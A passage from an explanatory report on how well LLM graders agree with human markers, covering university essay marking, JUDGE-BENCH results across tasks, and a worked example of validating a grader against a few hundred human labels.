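| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| Best combination of the three | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. A department at Manchester Metropolitan that relied on the Cambridge results would have chosen the wrong model and expected about twice the agreement it got.

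The combined machine marks differed from the human marks by an average of 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge, and differences in the mix of grades explain little of this gap. Corsi and colleagues calculated that giving the two universities the same mix of grades would remove only about 0.4 of the 3.1 points. Even among assignments that people had marked in the 60s, the average difference was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

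The remaining gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. Each assignment has only one final human mark, so there is no way to tell whether Manchester Metropolitan's markers were less consistent. If they were, the models might be equally good at both universities, but validating them at Cambridge would still create the wrong expectation for Manchester Metropolitan.

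Prompts that did well at one university did not reliably do well at another, although the samples were small. Across 27 prompts, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Giving Gemini the university's full rubric increased its average error by 1.26 marks.

Using several models doesn't solve the problem. The three models missed the human mark in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were independent. They conclude that agreement among models can hide a shared bias. Some of the overlap may instead come from the human marks, since an unusually low one will make three accurate models all look too generous. But the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people, so their agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

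There is also evidence that some results carry over between datasets and to new topics. With the short prompt, Kucia and colleagues' five models ranked in the same order by QWK on ASAP 2.0, ELLIPSE and DREsS. With the full rubric, the only change was that the two weakest models swapped places on DREsS. In the TOEFL study, a grader trained on essays from two prompts had a QWK between 0.677 and 0.730 on each of eight others, and it did no better on topics close to those in its training data.

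These findings are compatible with Corsi and colleagues' results. Kucia and colleagues' models differed enormously in quality, so their order was easy to reproduce. The three models at the British universities were much closer in quality, and some changes in their order could be due to chance. The eight TOEFL prompts belong to one exam with one rubric, so they test little beyond a change of topic. A stable ranking also doesn't mean stable agreement, since the best model's QWK with the short prompt was 0.53 on ASAP 2.0 and 0.32 on ELLIPSE.

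A grader's severity transfers especially poorly from one setting to another. Sunkavalli used models to score the same Brazilian essays with an analytic rubric and then with a holistic one. Switching rubrics made grading up to 0.79 standard deviations harsher or 0.41 more lenient, depending on the model. A severity correction fitted under one rubric could therefore make scores worse under another.

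Agreement varies even more across kinds of task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-judged items. The table shows some results for two of the stronger models. The figures are Cohen's kappa for the first three rows and Spearman correlations for the rest. The last column is an estimate of how well one person agrees with the group's combined judgement.

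| Task and dataset | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, ordinary cases) | 0.84 | 0.72 | – |
| Following instructions (LLMBar, misleading cases) | 0.58 | 0.20 | – |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
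| Chat replies (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was clearly better than Mixtral on one set of news summaries and clearly worse on the other, so a ranking may not hold even for the same kind of text. Human disagreement doesn't explain the variation between tasks. The estimates for one person are fairly similar on recipes and chat replies, but GPT-4o exceeded the estimate on recipes and reached less than half of it on chat replies.

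All the models tested in JUDGE-BENCH are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better on many of these tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues found that the models agreed more closely with people on human-written text than on text from other models. They suspect that LLMs are biased towards machine-written text, but the two groups of datasets also involve different tasks. Whatever the cause, good agreement on pupils' essays is weak evidence that a grader will agree with people on chatbot answers.

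### Checking a grader on its own task

Validating a grader on the task where it will be used can take only a few hundred human judgements. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how compressing language models to make them cheaper to run affects their financial skills. They needed a grader to decide whether numerical answers were correct, for example by accepting 0.146 as equivalent to 14.6%. They chose a DeepSeek model and tested it on answers from their own experiment.

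A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 3,000 of the answers without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. The two disagreed on 252. Since at least one grader had to be wrong on each of these, one of the researchers labelled them all, along with another 252 on which the graders agreed, again without seeing the verdicts.

Disputed answers made up half of the labelled sample but only 8.4% of the 3,000, so the researchers weighted each half by its share of the 3,000. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83. It matched the human on about three in five of the disputed answers, which implies about 94% agreement on the undisputed ones. Without weighting, overall agreement would have been about 77%.

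The same numbers imply that both graders disagreed with the human on about 6% of the answers where they agreed with each other. Comparing one LLM with the other could not have revealed those cases. The human labels may also be wrong, since they came from one person, who was also one of the researchers.

Ye and colleagues then checked whether the remaining disagreement affected their conclusions. They had Claude regrade every answer, which raised the scores by 4 to 15 points. The differences between models compressed with different sample texts kept the same direction, and all the significant ones stayed significant. The grader was therefore good enough for determining which sample text worked better, even though the percentage of correct answers depended heavily on the choice of grader.
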